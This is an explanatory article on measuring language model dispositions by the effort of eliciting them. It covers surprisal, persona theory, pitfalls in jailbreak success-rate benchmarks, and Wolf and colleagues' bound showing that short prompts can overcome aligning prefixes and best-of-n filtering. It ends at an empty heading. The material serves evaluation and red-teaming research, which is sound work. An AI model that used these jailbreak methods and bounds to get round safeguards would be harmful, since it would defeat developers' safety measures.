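# Elicitation cost and reachability bounds for language model behaviors

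## What it means to measure a disposition by the effort of eliciting it

The elicitation cost of a behavior is the least effort, in a stated unit, that anyone has found to make a language model show that behavior at a stated rate. Effort may be measured by prompt length, the number of examples in the prompt, the number of attempts, search time, or the amount of change to the model itself. Researchers are interested in elicitation cost because they want to know what a model is disposed to do. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. These tendencies vary in strength, and finding one prompt that elicits a behavior does not establish how strong the tendency is.

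Suppose a user asks two models, Thistle and Clover, for their opinions of a poem. Thistle insults the poet after the user adds one mild sentence saying that its last answer was a little long. Clover stays polite after that remark and most others, but if the user first pastes in two hundred sample exchanges in which an assistant insults a poet, Clover insults this poet too, perhaps in the same words as Thistle. A test that records only whether a model produces insults would give both models the same result, though most people would still say that they differ. Explaining how they differ requires knowing how a prompt acts on a model.

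### Prompts and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes the model formally as a conditional distribution over next tokens given a context, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

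The prompt is the text that the user supplies at the start, and it acts only through the condition in that formula. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities but not the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. When a model adapts its output to examples in the prompt, researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each example a demonstration or shot. Clover's two hundred exchanges are two hundred demonstrations. They must fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can take in at once, so the length of any real prompt is limited.

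The effort needed to elicit a behavior also depends on the kind of model being prompted. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual two stages of training. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned to predict how books, articles, code and forum discussions continue. A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if the prompt lays out the request as a dialogue for it to complete. In post-training, developers adjust the weights to make the assistant's replies in such dialogues more helpful and less harmful, which produces a chat-tuned model. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) centers its theory on tuned models partly because untuned ones behave badly with little effort. An insult from a base model is therefore a different finding from the same insult from a chat-tuned model.

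The probabilities allow a first, rough comparison of Thistle and Clover. The surprisal of an output is the negative logarithm of its probability given the context, or −log p(a | c) in the notation of *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026). The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. Suppose an insult has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole insult is their product, 1/256, so its surprisal is 8 bits, or about 5.5 nats. This equals the sum of the tokens' surprisals, which are 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits.

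Now let the insult have a surprisal of 3 bits in Thistle after the mild remark, and 20 bits in Clover. Thistle produces it in one reply out of eight, Clover in about one out of a million. Put the two hundred demonstrations in front and let Clover's figure fall to 1 bit, or one reply in two. The demonstrations have removed 19 bits of surprisal, on average a little under a tenth of a bit apiece. (Nothing guarantees that they contribute equally.)

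Surprisal is measured for one exact string, but a behavior covers many strings, so the behavior can be much more likely than any one of them. If Clover has 1,024 different insults available at 20 bits each, the chance that it produces one of them is about one in a thousand, or 10 bits. Surprisal also differs from elicitation cost. Linguists sometimes treat surprisal as the cost of an utterance to its speaker or listener, whereas elicitation cost is the effort that a person outside the model spends on getting the output. A high surprisal under one prompt does not show that a better prompt would be hard to find.

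### One model, many characters

A model that has learned to continue any document has to continue documents by very different people. Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of authors. A-type authors accept one set of propositions, B-type authors accept a different set, and O-type authors accept everything in both, including contradictions. Each article has a single, unidentified author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network on them to predict the next proposition.

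Articles sampled from the trained network contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's own articles did. Individual articles were more consistent, with 31% fitting an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only an O-type author. A simple linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network had learned to write as each type of author. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on authors who disagree to hold, as a whole, a belief about any given proposition, and that beliefs belong instead to the authors it models in context.

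This is a toy example, and Andreas grants that real models infer their authors far less cleanly, but the general idea has lasted. In September 2022, the writer Janus proposed that a language model is a simulator, rather than an agent with goals of its own or an oracle built to answer questions. Astral Codex Ten later explained the proposal to readers who knew only ChatGPT. This view separates the rule that continues the text from the characters who appear in it. Marks and colleagues call their version the persona selection model and credit earlier writing, from Andreas and Janus to nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025). They hold that pre-training gives the model a large repertoire of characters, or personas, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes models that can represent many personas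 but typically default to the Assistant.

People who regularly prompted these systems learned that one success shows very little. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) observed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, responds to a prompt with a distribution over how any person might continue it, not how one particular person would. A transcript is therefore one sample from the continuations of many possible writers, and the prompt determines which writers those are.

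*Interview with a squirrel*, a post on Janelle Shane's blog AI Weirdness, responds to a Google engineer who came to believe, after an interview, that the company's LaMDA model was conscious. Shane wrote the introduction and the reporter's questions for several interviews and let GPT-3 fill in the answers. GPT-3 described the joys of being a squirrel, and in other interviews it answered as a tyrannosaur, a former vacuum cleaner and the Chicago River. Shane anticipated the complaint that her questions were leading, and replied that interviews with a supposedly conscious AI also lead the model towards a script that is common in the online text it was trained on. A handful of transcripts is enough to support her criticism of the interview method. If an interview can get a model to say it is a squirrel as easily as it can get it to say it is conscious, the model's answer is not evidence for either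 claim.

Cases from chat-tuned models can look more sinister but have the same structure. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-sentence in which the model warns itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence by naming the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a runaway AI's ambition. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training would have encouraged that goal, and suggest that the model drew on familiar stories about AI. The half-sentence already presupposed a secret goal, so the model only had to name one.

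Eliciting bad behavior can still be informative. After post-training, the model has one default persona, so bad behavior in reply to an innocuous message is harder to attribute to the prompt giving it a different role. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether a model might have sources of agency outside the Assistant. Failing to elicit bad behavior is not informative, because the prompt may have been the wrong one. Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that prompting should be regarded as behavioral science. By that standard, a single transcript is one observation without a control, whether or not it shows the behavior.

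### Existence, cost and ordinary frequency

Much confusion about what a model "will do" comes from conflating three questions: whether any prompt produces the behavior, how much effort the easiest such prompt takes, and how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

The question of existence is whether a behavior is reachable, meaning that some allowed prompt makes the model produce it at the stated rate. Thistle and Clover get the same answer, and almost every other model may too. Wolf and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a suitable prompt exists for any behavior to which the model gives more than zero probability. Reachability may therefore be a poor way to tell models apart, but it can still matter a great deal to someone who needs a guarantee that a behavior never occurs.

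Cost is where the two models differ, at one mild sentence against two hundred demonstrations.

How often a behavior appears depends on how much the model is used as well as on the model itself. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that an output sampled for that query shows the behavior. For many queries this probability is small but not zero, often below one in a hundred, so a tester who samples one answer per query will usually miss the behavior. Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few worst queries, which the paper describes with a threshold, Q(n), set so that one query in n has an elicitation probability at least that high. A trial with a thousand queries will typically include about one from the worst thousandth, while a service that answers ten million will typically include about one from the worst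 ten-millionth, where the behavior may be far more likely.

A behavior's elicitation cost does not determine its frequency. A third hypothetical model, Nettle, insults the user whenever the prompt contains a certain obsolete word. Its elicitation cost is only a token or two, but the insults almost never occur because nobody types the word. Clover's elicitation cost is two hundred demonstrations, yet it would insult people all day at a firm of comedy writers who pasted their archive of heckles into the prompt every morning. An operator who wants to predict next month's complaints needs the frequency. Elicitation cost is more useful to someone worried about a determined user, or about a model whose surroundings will change.

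Most published measurements of tendencies are some form of frequency. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the word "propensities" for systematic tendencies in a model's behavior, and object that current practice reduces them to average rates that depend on the mix of situations in the benchmark. For example, doubling the share of provoking questions makes the model look ruder. Such tests can also fail to separate tendency from ability, because a model that rarely does something may be unable to do it.

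As a remedy, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues place each model at a point θ on a scale, say from reckless to timid, and give each test question a band of values within which a model tends to succeed. One question offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, or $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a model can fail by being too cautious or not cautious enough. The chance of success is, up to a scaling factor, the product of two logistic (S-shaped) curves, σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)), where b_l and b_u are the edges of the band and a sets how steep the edges are. A model's measured propensity is the value of θ that best explains its answers. Values estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks held out from it, and there is no particular reason to expect an average rate to do the same. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues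 also incited models in each direction and measured how far θ moved. In effect, they held the incitement fixed and measured the change in θ, whereas measuring elicitation cost would mean finding how much incitement a given change requires.

### The proposal, and the doubt about it

The proposal is to measure a disposition by how much effort it takes to elicit the behavior. A wine glass and an oak table will both break, but people call the glass fragile because it takes so little force to break it. The persona picture gives a reason to expect something similar in language models. If a prompt works as evidence about which character is speaking, a behavior that appears after one mild sentence belongs to the default character or a similar one, while a behavior that takes two hundred demonstrations belongs to a character that the model initially gave very little weight. The effort required would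 then track how far the behavior is from what the model does by default, and unlike an average rate, it would not change with the mix of questions users ask.

A search for prompts gives only an upper bound on the effort needed to elicit a behavior, and that bound depends on the searcher's ingenuity, because an easier prompt may remain unfound. Reynolds and McDonell revisited the French-to-English translation tests in OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper, where performance had risen with the number of demonstrations. On a 13-billion-parameter version of the model, ten demonstrations in the original style scored 27.9, while a bare layout with the names of the two languages, a colon after each and no demonstrations scored 33.3. Someone who counted demonstrations in the original prompts would have concluded that translation needed ten or more, when it needed none. On a smaller version, the ten demonstrations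 kept a slight lead, 25.1 to 23.5. Adding one demonstration to the bare layout lowered the larger model's score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

The other difficulty is that it is unclear what a long prompt does. Reynolds and McDonell argue that the demonstrations in a translation prompt locate a task that the model has already learned. A handful of sentence pairs is too little to teach a model French, so the French must already have been in the weights. They also note that when a prompt consists of many instances of one pattern, hardly any continuation is plausible except another instance. This second point is a problem for the proposal. Clover's two hundred demonstrations may have uncovered a rude character that was already in the model, or they may have supplied the rudeness themselves, with Clover continuing the pattern as it would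 almost any other. Two hundred examples of a greeting in a language the user had just invented might well get Clover to produce that greeting too, but we would not say that Clover had a standing disposition to produce it.

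## Specifying the behavior, the threshold and the unit of effort

The figure of two hundred demonstrations for Clover rests on decisions that the story left out. Someone had to decide what counts as an insult, how often Clover must produce one, and what sort of prompt was fair. Other decisions would give another figure, and the change could easily be larger than the difference between Clover and Thistle. A careful tester therefore writes these choices down before sending the first prompt:

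1. The target, which may be an exact string, a class of outputs, or a policy (a way of responding across many inputs).
2. The judge that decides whether an output counts, with its error rates.
3. The inputs on which the model has to show the behavior.
4. The success rate, and how many tries each input gets.
5. The decoding method, which is the rule for picking tokens from the model's probabilities.
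6. The allowed prompts.
7. The baseline, meaning what the model does without the added prompt.
8. The unit of effort.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses most of these choices for attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests that a tester gets a model to fulfil with a fixed amount of effort. Elicitation cost is the effort needed to reach a fixed level of success, so a mistake that spoils one figure will usually spoil the other.

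### The target and the judge

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write prompts for another. In some tasks, the target was an exact string y, and the first model had to find the prompt x that maximizes p(y | x). In others, the second model's output had to meet a written criterion, and a third model checked whether it did.

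If the behavior is defined as an exact string, a tester needs no judge and can compute the string's probability without sampling any replies. But few people care about one particular string. An operator who worries that Clover will insult a poet wants to know the probability of any insult, however it is worded.

When the behavior is specified as a class of outputs, the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attack methods on three models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies in three ways. One method, which translated the requests into languages with little training data, had a success rate of 96.0% under a judge that only looked for stock phrases of refusal, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% under a language model following detailed scoring instructions. The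 researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help. No judge was the strictest for every method. For a method based on fictional scenarios, the success rate was zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the language model.

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce different measured rates for two models that show a behavior equally often. If r is the true rate of the behavior, h the share of outputs with the behavior that the judge flags, and f the share of outputs without it that the judge flags, the measured rate is on average h·r + f·(1 − r). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both show the behavior half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's outputs. If h is 0.9 and f is 0.3 for the first model, its measured rate is 60%. If h is 0.76 and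 f is 0.16 for the second, its measured rate is 46%. With a threshold of 50%, the tester would stop at this prompt for the first model but keep adding demonstrations for the second.

Testing for a policy requires a set of inputs as well as a judge. The claim that a model "insults every poet, whatever the poem" covers poems the tester has not tried, so the test poems should resemble them. Published tests sometimes include prompts that don't fit the behavior they are meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 prompts that an earlier benchmark had presented as violations of AI companies' usage policies, and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Answering prompts that don't fit the behavior, however many there are, does not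 show that a model has it.

### The success rate and the decoding method

A 90% success rate can describe prompts with different effects. Suppose one prompt makes Clover insult nine poets out of ten every time and the tenth never, while another gives every poet a 90% chance of an insult in each reply. With one reply per poet, both prompts score 90%. With ten replies per poet, counting a success if at least one is insulting, the first prompt still scores 90% and the second almost 100%.

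Comparing attack methods that get different numbers of tries has misled people. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first method got 392 replies to each request and the second got one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison does not show that the first method was better.

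The decoding method matters for a similar reason. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so, hardware quirks aside, a given prompt always gets the same reply and its success rate is either 0 or 1. If Clover has a 40% chance of starting an insult and a 60% chance of starting a compliment, greedy decoding will never show the insult, though random sampling often will. Most sampling software also has a temperature setting, and higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely.

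Chouldechova and colleagues ran two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful prompts, sampling 49 replies from each of 49 decoding configurations. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of 49 succeeded rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success probability for many prompts but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

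### The allowed prompts and the baseline

A tester may allow only readable text, any sequence of tokens, or input vectors that match no token (soft prompts). Allowing more kinds of input can lower the minimum effort needed to elicit a behavior but can't raise it, though a search may do worse in the larger space. Li and colleagues penalize prompts to which the model assigns low probability, because unrestricted searches often produce gibberish prompts. Cosma (2026), in *Prompting Complexity*, similarly defines a text's complexity as the length of the shortest plausible prompt that makes a model produce that text under deterministic decoding.

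A readable prompt can still be one that a tester might want to exclude, such as a request to repeat a sentence, which usually works. In some of Li and colleagues' training runs, the prompt-writing model used almost nothing but such requests. The researchers had to penalize strategies it had already found before it would try others, such as giving the first half of a well-known sentence and letting the target model finish it. Anyone measuring elicitation cost has to decide in advance whether a prompt may contain the output it is meant to elicit.

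The baseline should get as many tries as the prompt under test. In an earlier benchmark of 17 attack methods, the best method had a success rate of 88% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with about 50 tries per request, while the baseline was a single try with the bare request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each bare request 50 times at a high temperature and got 83%. They used a different judge, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the best method's apparent success could have come from repeated tries.

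Researchers who define the behavior, threshold and unit of effort after seeing the results may be tempted to loosen their criteria, because a search for prompts produces many near misses. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations, which means recording the plan before collecting the data.

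### The unit of effort

The units in use differ in what they count and in who is able to count it.

| Unit | What the tester counts | Who can measure it, with what access | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Examples of the behavior placed before the request | Anyone with a text interface and a long enough context window | The length and quality of each example |
| Prompt tokens | Tokens in the shortest successful prompt found | Anyone with a text interface and the program that splits text into tokens | The search that found the prompt |
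| Attempts | Replies sampled before a success | Anyone who can resample, within the provider's limits | The computing cost of each attempt |
| Search compute | Model calls or arithmetic operations spent on the search | Outside users can count calls; searches that use gradients need the weights | The ingenuity that went into the search method |
| Expert hours | Working time of people writing prompts | An organization that can hire testers and log their time; text access is enough | Differences in skill |
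| Trained parameters or bits | Weights changed, or the bits needed to describe the change | Someone who holds the weights | The data and computing time used in training |

The units of effort are also hard to separate, because the number of tokens in the best prompt found can depend on how much compute the search used. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025), a study of small models that predict binary sequences, found that the best prompt never got shorter as the permitted length grew and sometimes jumped to a much longer one. Earlier reports that short prompts work better may therefore reflect too little searching among long prompts, which are far more numerous.

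Attempts differ in price too. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a way of varying a model's answers by splitting the same prompt into tokens differently each time. The unusual splits generally use more tokens, so two testers who make the same number of attempts may process quite different amounts of text. On a programming benchmark, this method needed more prompt tokens for each gain in the pass rate than ordinary resampling did. Nguyen and colleagues found that the allowance of attempts could even reverse a ranking. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a single fictional scenario by 32 percentage points on one model when it had up to 25 replies to the scenario's one. When both had at most five, it lost by 50 points. (The researchers had also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not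 explain the whole reversal.)

Token counts also weight all tokens equally. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) instead measures a string by its code length under a frozen reference model, which is the string's surprisal in bits. Ten words of ordinary English have far fewer bits than ten random tokens. This makes some sense as a measure of effort, because a search that follows the model's probabilities will reach the ordinary words first.

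Two units can put the same pair of models in opposite orders. Take two more invented models, Sorrel and Bramble, and let the threshold be an even chance of getting an insult:

| | Sorrel | Bramble |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an insult per reply, with no demonstrations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Attempts needed, with no demonstrations | about 6,900 | about 140 |
| Demonstrations needed, with one attempt | 8 | 64 |

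Sorrel lapses rarely and Bramble fairly often, but Sorrel is quicker to follow examples. Both rankings are valid, and which one matters depends on how people use the model. Bramble is the greater risk for a poetry website whose visitors can only press "try again", and Sorrel for a firm whose staff paste long documents into the prompt.

### Pass's attempt at a common unit

Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, proposes a way to put some of these quantities on one scale. The paper's purpose is economic: it asks how much a person's hint contributed to a proof, program or other output that a model produced. For a model with no separate thinking stage, the value of a prompt p for an output z is

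log₂ [P(z | p) / P(z)],

where P(z) is the probability of z without the added prompt. A value of b bits means that the prompt made z 2^b times as likely. By this measure Clover's two hundred demonstrations were worth 19 bits, which made the exact insult about 524,000 times as likely. The value is negative when a prompt makes the output less likely. Anyone who can obtain the model's log probabilities for a given text can compute it by adding up the differences token by token.

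Pass connects the formula to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Here the machine is the language model with its prompt, and the program is the string of random bits that determines which tokens the sampler picks. An output with probability 1/256 has a surprisal of 8 bits and needs a program of about that length. Pass proves that the program is always less than 2 bits longer than the surprisal. Cosma's definition instead treats the prompt as the program. This is closer to elicitation cost, but the only known way to compute this complexity exactly is to go through the possible prompts, which takes exponential time.

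Many current models write out a stretch of thinking before they answer, and a good hint may save them most of it. Pass therefore charges for thinking. Take one particular run of thinking, cut it off after t tokens, and make the model answer. The cost at that point is

−log₂ P(z | prompt and first t thinking tokens) + log₂ κ(t),

where κ(t) is the price of the computation in token equivalents. The cost of the run is the lowest value at any cut-off. Suppose that without a hint the model reaches a one-half chance of the right answer after computation priced at 1,024 units. The cost is 1 + 10 = 11 bits. If a hint gets it there for 128 units, the cost is 1 + 7 = 8 bits, so the hint is worth 3 bits and makes the answer eight times cheaper to reproduce. The logarithm, an idea that Pass takes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, is what makes halving the computation worth as much as doubling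 the probability.

Thinking varies from run to run, so Pass takes the difference between the median cost over many runs with the prompt and the median cost over many runs without it. An average of the success probabilities could depend heavily on one run in a billion that happened to reach the key idea, so estimating it could take an impractical number of samples. Medians are also simpler to interpret, because 2^b is then exactly the ratio of the two median token costs.

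The median is a debatable choice for safety work, because a user may keep resampling in the hope of one rare success. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) treats information as the logarithm of a speed-up in search. Pass discusses that paper's alternative measure for tasks whose answers a program can check, which is the smallest value of t/F(t), where F(t) is the chance of finding a correct answer within t steps. Suppose 1% of runs succeed within 100 steps and half succeed within 50,000. The median is 50,000 steps, but someone who restarts every 100 steps can expect to succeed after about 10,000. Pass shows that adding a penalty of log₂(1/δ) bits for counting only the fastest fraction δ of runs, and choosing the δ that gives the lowest total, recovers this measure. It is still difficult to estimate.

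Pass tested the median version on twelve problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In one problem, 300 birds visit a lake on the first day, twice as many on the second, and 200 fewer on the third than on the second. The answer is the total, 1,300. The prompt was the first step of the reference solution, placed at the start of the model's thinking. Pass sampled 64 runs with this prompt and 64 without it.

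In six of the twelve problems, the hint had a positive value at the median and at the 20th and 80th percentiles of cost. In five of those six, it made the correct answer less likely if the model had to answer at once. It helped only because the model then needed less thinking, so the simpler formula would have given it a negative value. In the other six problems, the effect ranged from harmful to negligible or mixed, although the hint was a correct step. Some of the gains nearly vanished when Pass weighted thinking tokens at the rate for reading text instead of the rate for generating it, which is 32 times higher. Pass presents the experiment as an illustration, and twelve problems on one small model cannot support much more. By the paper's bound, 64 runs per side guarantee only, with about 97% probability, that each estimated median lies between the true 30th and 70th percentiles.

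A more basic limitation of prompt value as a unit for elicitation is that it measures what a prompt achieves but not the effort of finding it. For "any insult", the simple formula gives 12.3 bits for Sorrel's eight demonstrations and 6.6 for Bramble's sixty-four, mostly because Sorrel started from a lower probability.

### Why the target decides the value

Pass points out that it is easy to construct a prompt with a very high value. Let z be 50 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 65,536, which is 2^16. Without help, a typical string z has a surprisal of about 50 × 16 = 800 bits or more. If the prompt contains the string and an instruction to repeat it, the surprisal falls almost to zero. The prompt is then credited with some 800 bits for producing noise, about forty times the value of Clover's demonstrations. The same trick can inflate the value of a prompt for a worthwhile target.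 If a model has proved a theorem unaided, someone can attach a random string to the proof, declare the whole text to be the target, and supply the string in a prompt. The prompt then gets nearly the full value of the string, even though it contributed nothing to the proof.

Pass holds that the formula gives the correct result for the declared target, so the remedy for this problem is to declare a better target. When a program can check the output, the target can be the program's verdict, "accepted", which can't be padded. When no such program exists, Pass suggests paraphrasing the output before scoring it, in the hope of removing noise, but leaves this idea for future work.

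The Clover example shows how much the declared target can change the result, even without trickery. The demonstrations raised the log-probability of one exact insult by 19 bits, but that of any insult at all by only 9 to 10 bits, because the probability of an insult started at about one in a thousand and cannot exceed one. The broader target also removes the reward for random padding, but not for dictation, since a prompt that spells out an insult and asks Clover to repeat it could still gain close to 10 bits.

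## The theorem that a long enough prompt can elicit any behavior the model contains

After choosing a target, a judge and a unit of effort, a tester still has to guess how long a prompt to try. Wolf and colleagues derive an answer, measured in sentences, from a mathematical framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. Under its assumptions, a handful of sentences is enough to elicit even a behavior with a chance of one in billions. It is much less certain that real models satisfy those assumptions.

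### The score and the two components

In this framework, a function B scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behavior, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it may produce next, weighted by their probabilities. If Clover has a 99% chance of answering a poem with a compliment worth +1 and a 1% chance of an insult worth −1, its score is 0.98. A prompt can raise or lower this score. Wolf and colleagues assume that B's scores are always correct. They also score only the next sentence, so a reply that opens rudely and then apologizes counts as rude.

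They then split the unprompted model's distribution P into an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The component weight α is the share that goes to P₋, and in a well-tuned model it should be tiny. The formula applies to whole texts. A single random draw before the first word picks either a rude writer, with probability α, or a polite one, and that writer produces the entire text. Wolf and colleagues justify the split by pointing to the training data. A model trained on many sources resembles a mixture of those sources, which can be divided into the ill-behaved ones and the rest.

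The two components must also be distinguishable. Given some text written by P₋, the evidence that the next sentence also comes from the rude writer is the logarithm, in nats, of the ratio of its probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊. The average of this log ratio over sentences from P₋ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The distinguishability β is a lower bound on this average that holds for preceding text of any length. With β at 8, a typical sentence from the rude writer is at least e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable under P₋ as under P₊.

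Finally, P₋ must stay ill-behaved, meaning that its score after every possible prompt is no higher than some fixed negative number γ. A component that insults the user in its first sentence and is polite afterward fails this condition, no matter how bad the insult is.

### The theorem and its proof

Under these conditions, Wolf and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the whole model's score below γ + ε. The prompt has a length, in sentences, of

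(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4),

with natural logarithms. The proof builds the prompt out of text from P₋ itself. Each sentence adds more than β nats of evidence on average, so n sentences add more than βn. Some particular sequence of n sentences must do at least as well as the average, and that sequence is the prompt.

A reader who sees this text and knows only the starting weights would update by Bayes' rule. The odds of P₋ against P₊ begin at α/(1 − α), and the prompt multiplies them by at least e^(βn). The prompted model's probabilities shift in the same way, because they come from dividing one whole-text probability by another. The model's score therefore approaches the score of P₋, and Wolf and colleagues show that the gap is at most

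2 · ((1 − α)/α) · e^(−βn).

Setting e^(−βn) equal to αε/4 makes the gap smaller than ε, and solving for n gives the formula. (The proof has a little room to spare, since log 2 would have done in place of log 4.)

Suppose that log 1/α is 24, β is 8 and ε is 0.01. Wolf and colleagues consider values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β possible for Meta's Llama models. The rude writer starts with a weight of about one in 26 billion. The length comes to (24 + 4.6 + 1.4)/8, or about 3.75 sentences, so four sentences are enough. Making α a billion times smaller adds only log(10⁹)/8, or about 2.6 sentences, because every sentence multiplies the odds by the same large factor.

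The weight of P₋ changes abruptly as sentences are added to the prompt. The middle column of the table assumes that each sentence adds exactly 8 nats. The last column shows a second hypothetical model, where P₋ starts with a far larger weight but each sentence adds only 1 nat.

| Sentences from P₋ in the prompt | Weight of P₋ if log 1/α = 24 and β = 8 | Weight of P₋ if log 1/α = 3 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
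| 0 | 1 in 26 billion | 5% |
| 1 | 1 in 9 million | 12% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 28% |
| 3 | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 74% |

The framework thus predicts a sigmoid. If good sentences score 1 and bad ones 0, the prompted model's score stays below 1/(1 + e^(βn − log 1/α)), a curve that falls as n grows and has its midpoint at n = (log 1/α)/β. Both models in the table reach even odds at three sentences, but without any prompting one would be rude in about one reply in twenty and the other almost never. A tester who recorded only the length needed for a 50% success rate would give them the same elicitation cost. That length alone cannot separate how unlikely the component is (α) from how much evidence each sentence carries (β). Measuring the success rate at several lengths can, because the steepness of the curve depends only on β.

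The success rate guaranteed by the theorem is also limited. A long enough prompt brings the model's behavior arbitrarily close to that of P₋, which may itself be mixed. If the rude writer insults only 60% of poets and compliments the rest, its score is −0.2, and the theorem does not guarantee a lower score however long the prompt is.

Theorem 1 guarantees only that one suitable prompt exists, and such prompts might be rare. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues ask how often a random text from P₋ would work. This requires a limit on how widely the evidence varies. They call two components σ-similar if the variance of the total evidence in n sentences stays below nσ². A random text then works with probability at least 1 − δ once its length exceeds both twice the length in Theorem 1 and 4σ²/(β²δ). With the numbers above, δ = 0.1 and σ/β = 0.35, these lengths are 7.5 and 4.9 sentences. At least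 nine in ten random texts of eight sentences would therefore work, provided that the tester could sample from P₋.

### Aligning prefixes, conversations and best-of-n selection

Developers often place a fixed text before the user's words, telling the model to be helpful and polite. In the framework, this aligning prefix is evidence for the polite writer that the user has to outweigh. Polite replies earlier in the conversation have the same effect. If Clover politely refuses the first request for an insult, the refusal becomes part of the next turn's prompt and adds to the weight of P₊. A developer can also use best-of-n selection, which means sampling several candidate replies and sending only the best-scoring one.

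Wolf and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds with each of these safeguards, though each requires a longer prompt. In the table, β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that a polite sentence gives for P₊, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The examples use β = 8, β′/β = 1.5, σ/β = 0.35 and δ = 0.1.

| Safeguard | Sentences added to the length in Theorem 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|
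| Aligning prefix of m sentences | (β′/β)m + (σ/β)√(m/δ) + 1 | A ten-sentence prefix adds 19.5 |
| Conversation with r replies of m sentences each | r · [(β′/β)m + (σ/β)√(rm/δ) + 1] | Three two-sentence replies add about 20 |
| Best of n candidate replies | (log n)/β | 1,000 candidates add about 0.9 |

An aligning prefix increases the amount of text the user must write, roughly in proportion to the prefix's length. (The printed theorem for this case has log 1/δ in its main term, but the proof gives log 1/ε.) The proof needs the extra, openly rude sentence because the two writers may be hard to tell apart on neutral subjects. In a conversation, everything the model says adds to the required text in the same way, so a slow approach over many turns takes more text from the user than one long message.

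Best-of-n selection adds much less protection. A rude reply gets through only if all n candidates come from P₋, and the chance of that is the weight of P₋ raised to the power n. After four sentences that weight is 99.97%, so a thousand candidates are all rude about 71% of the time. After five sentences they are all rude more than 99.9% of the time. Generating a thousand replies to each message therefore gives the developer only one more sentence of protection.

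The theorem on prefixes rests on the questionable assumption that a prefix is a sample of text from the polite writer and counts only as evidence about who is speaking. A real prefix consists largely of instructions, such as a rule never to insult the user, and a model might keep following a rule after any amount of rude text. The added lengths are also upper bounds, so they do not show that a prefix gives that much protection. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the default aligning prompt delayed the change by only about one sentence.

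### The experiment on Llama 2

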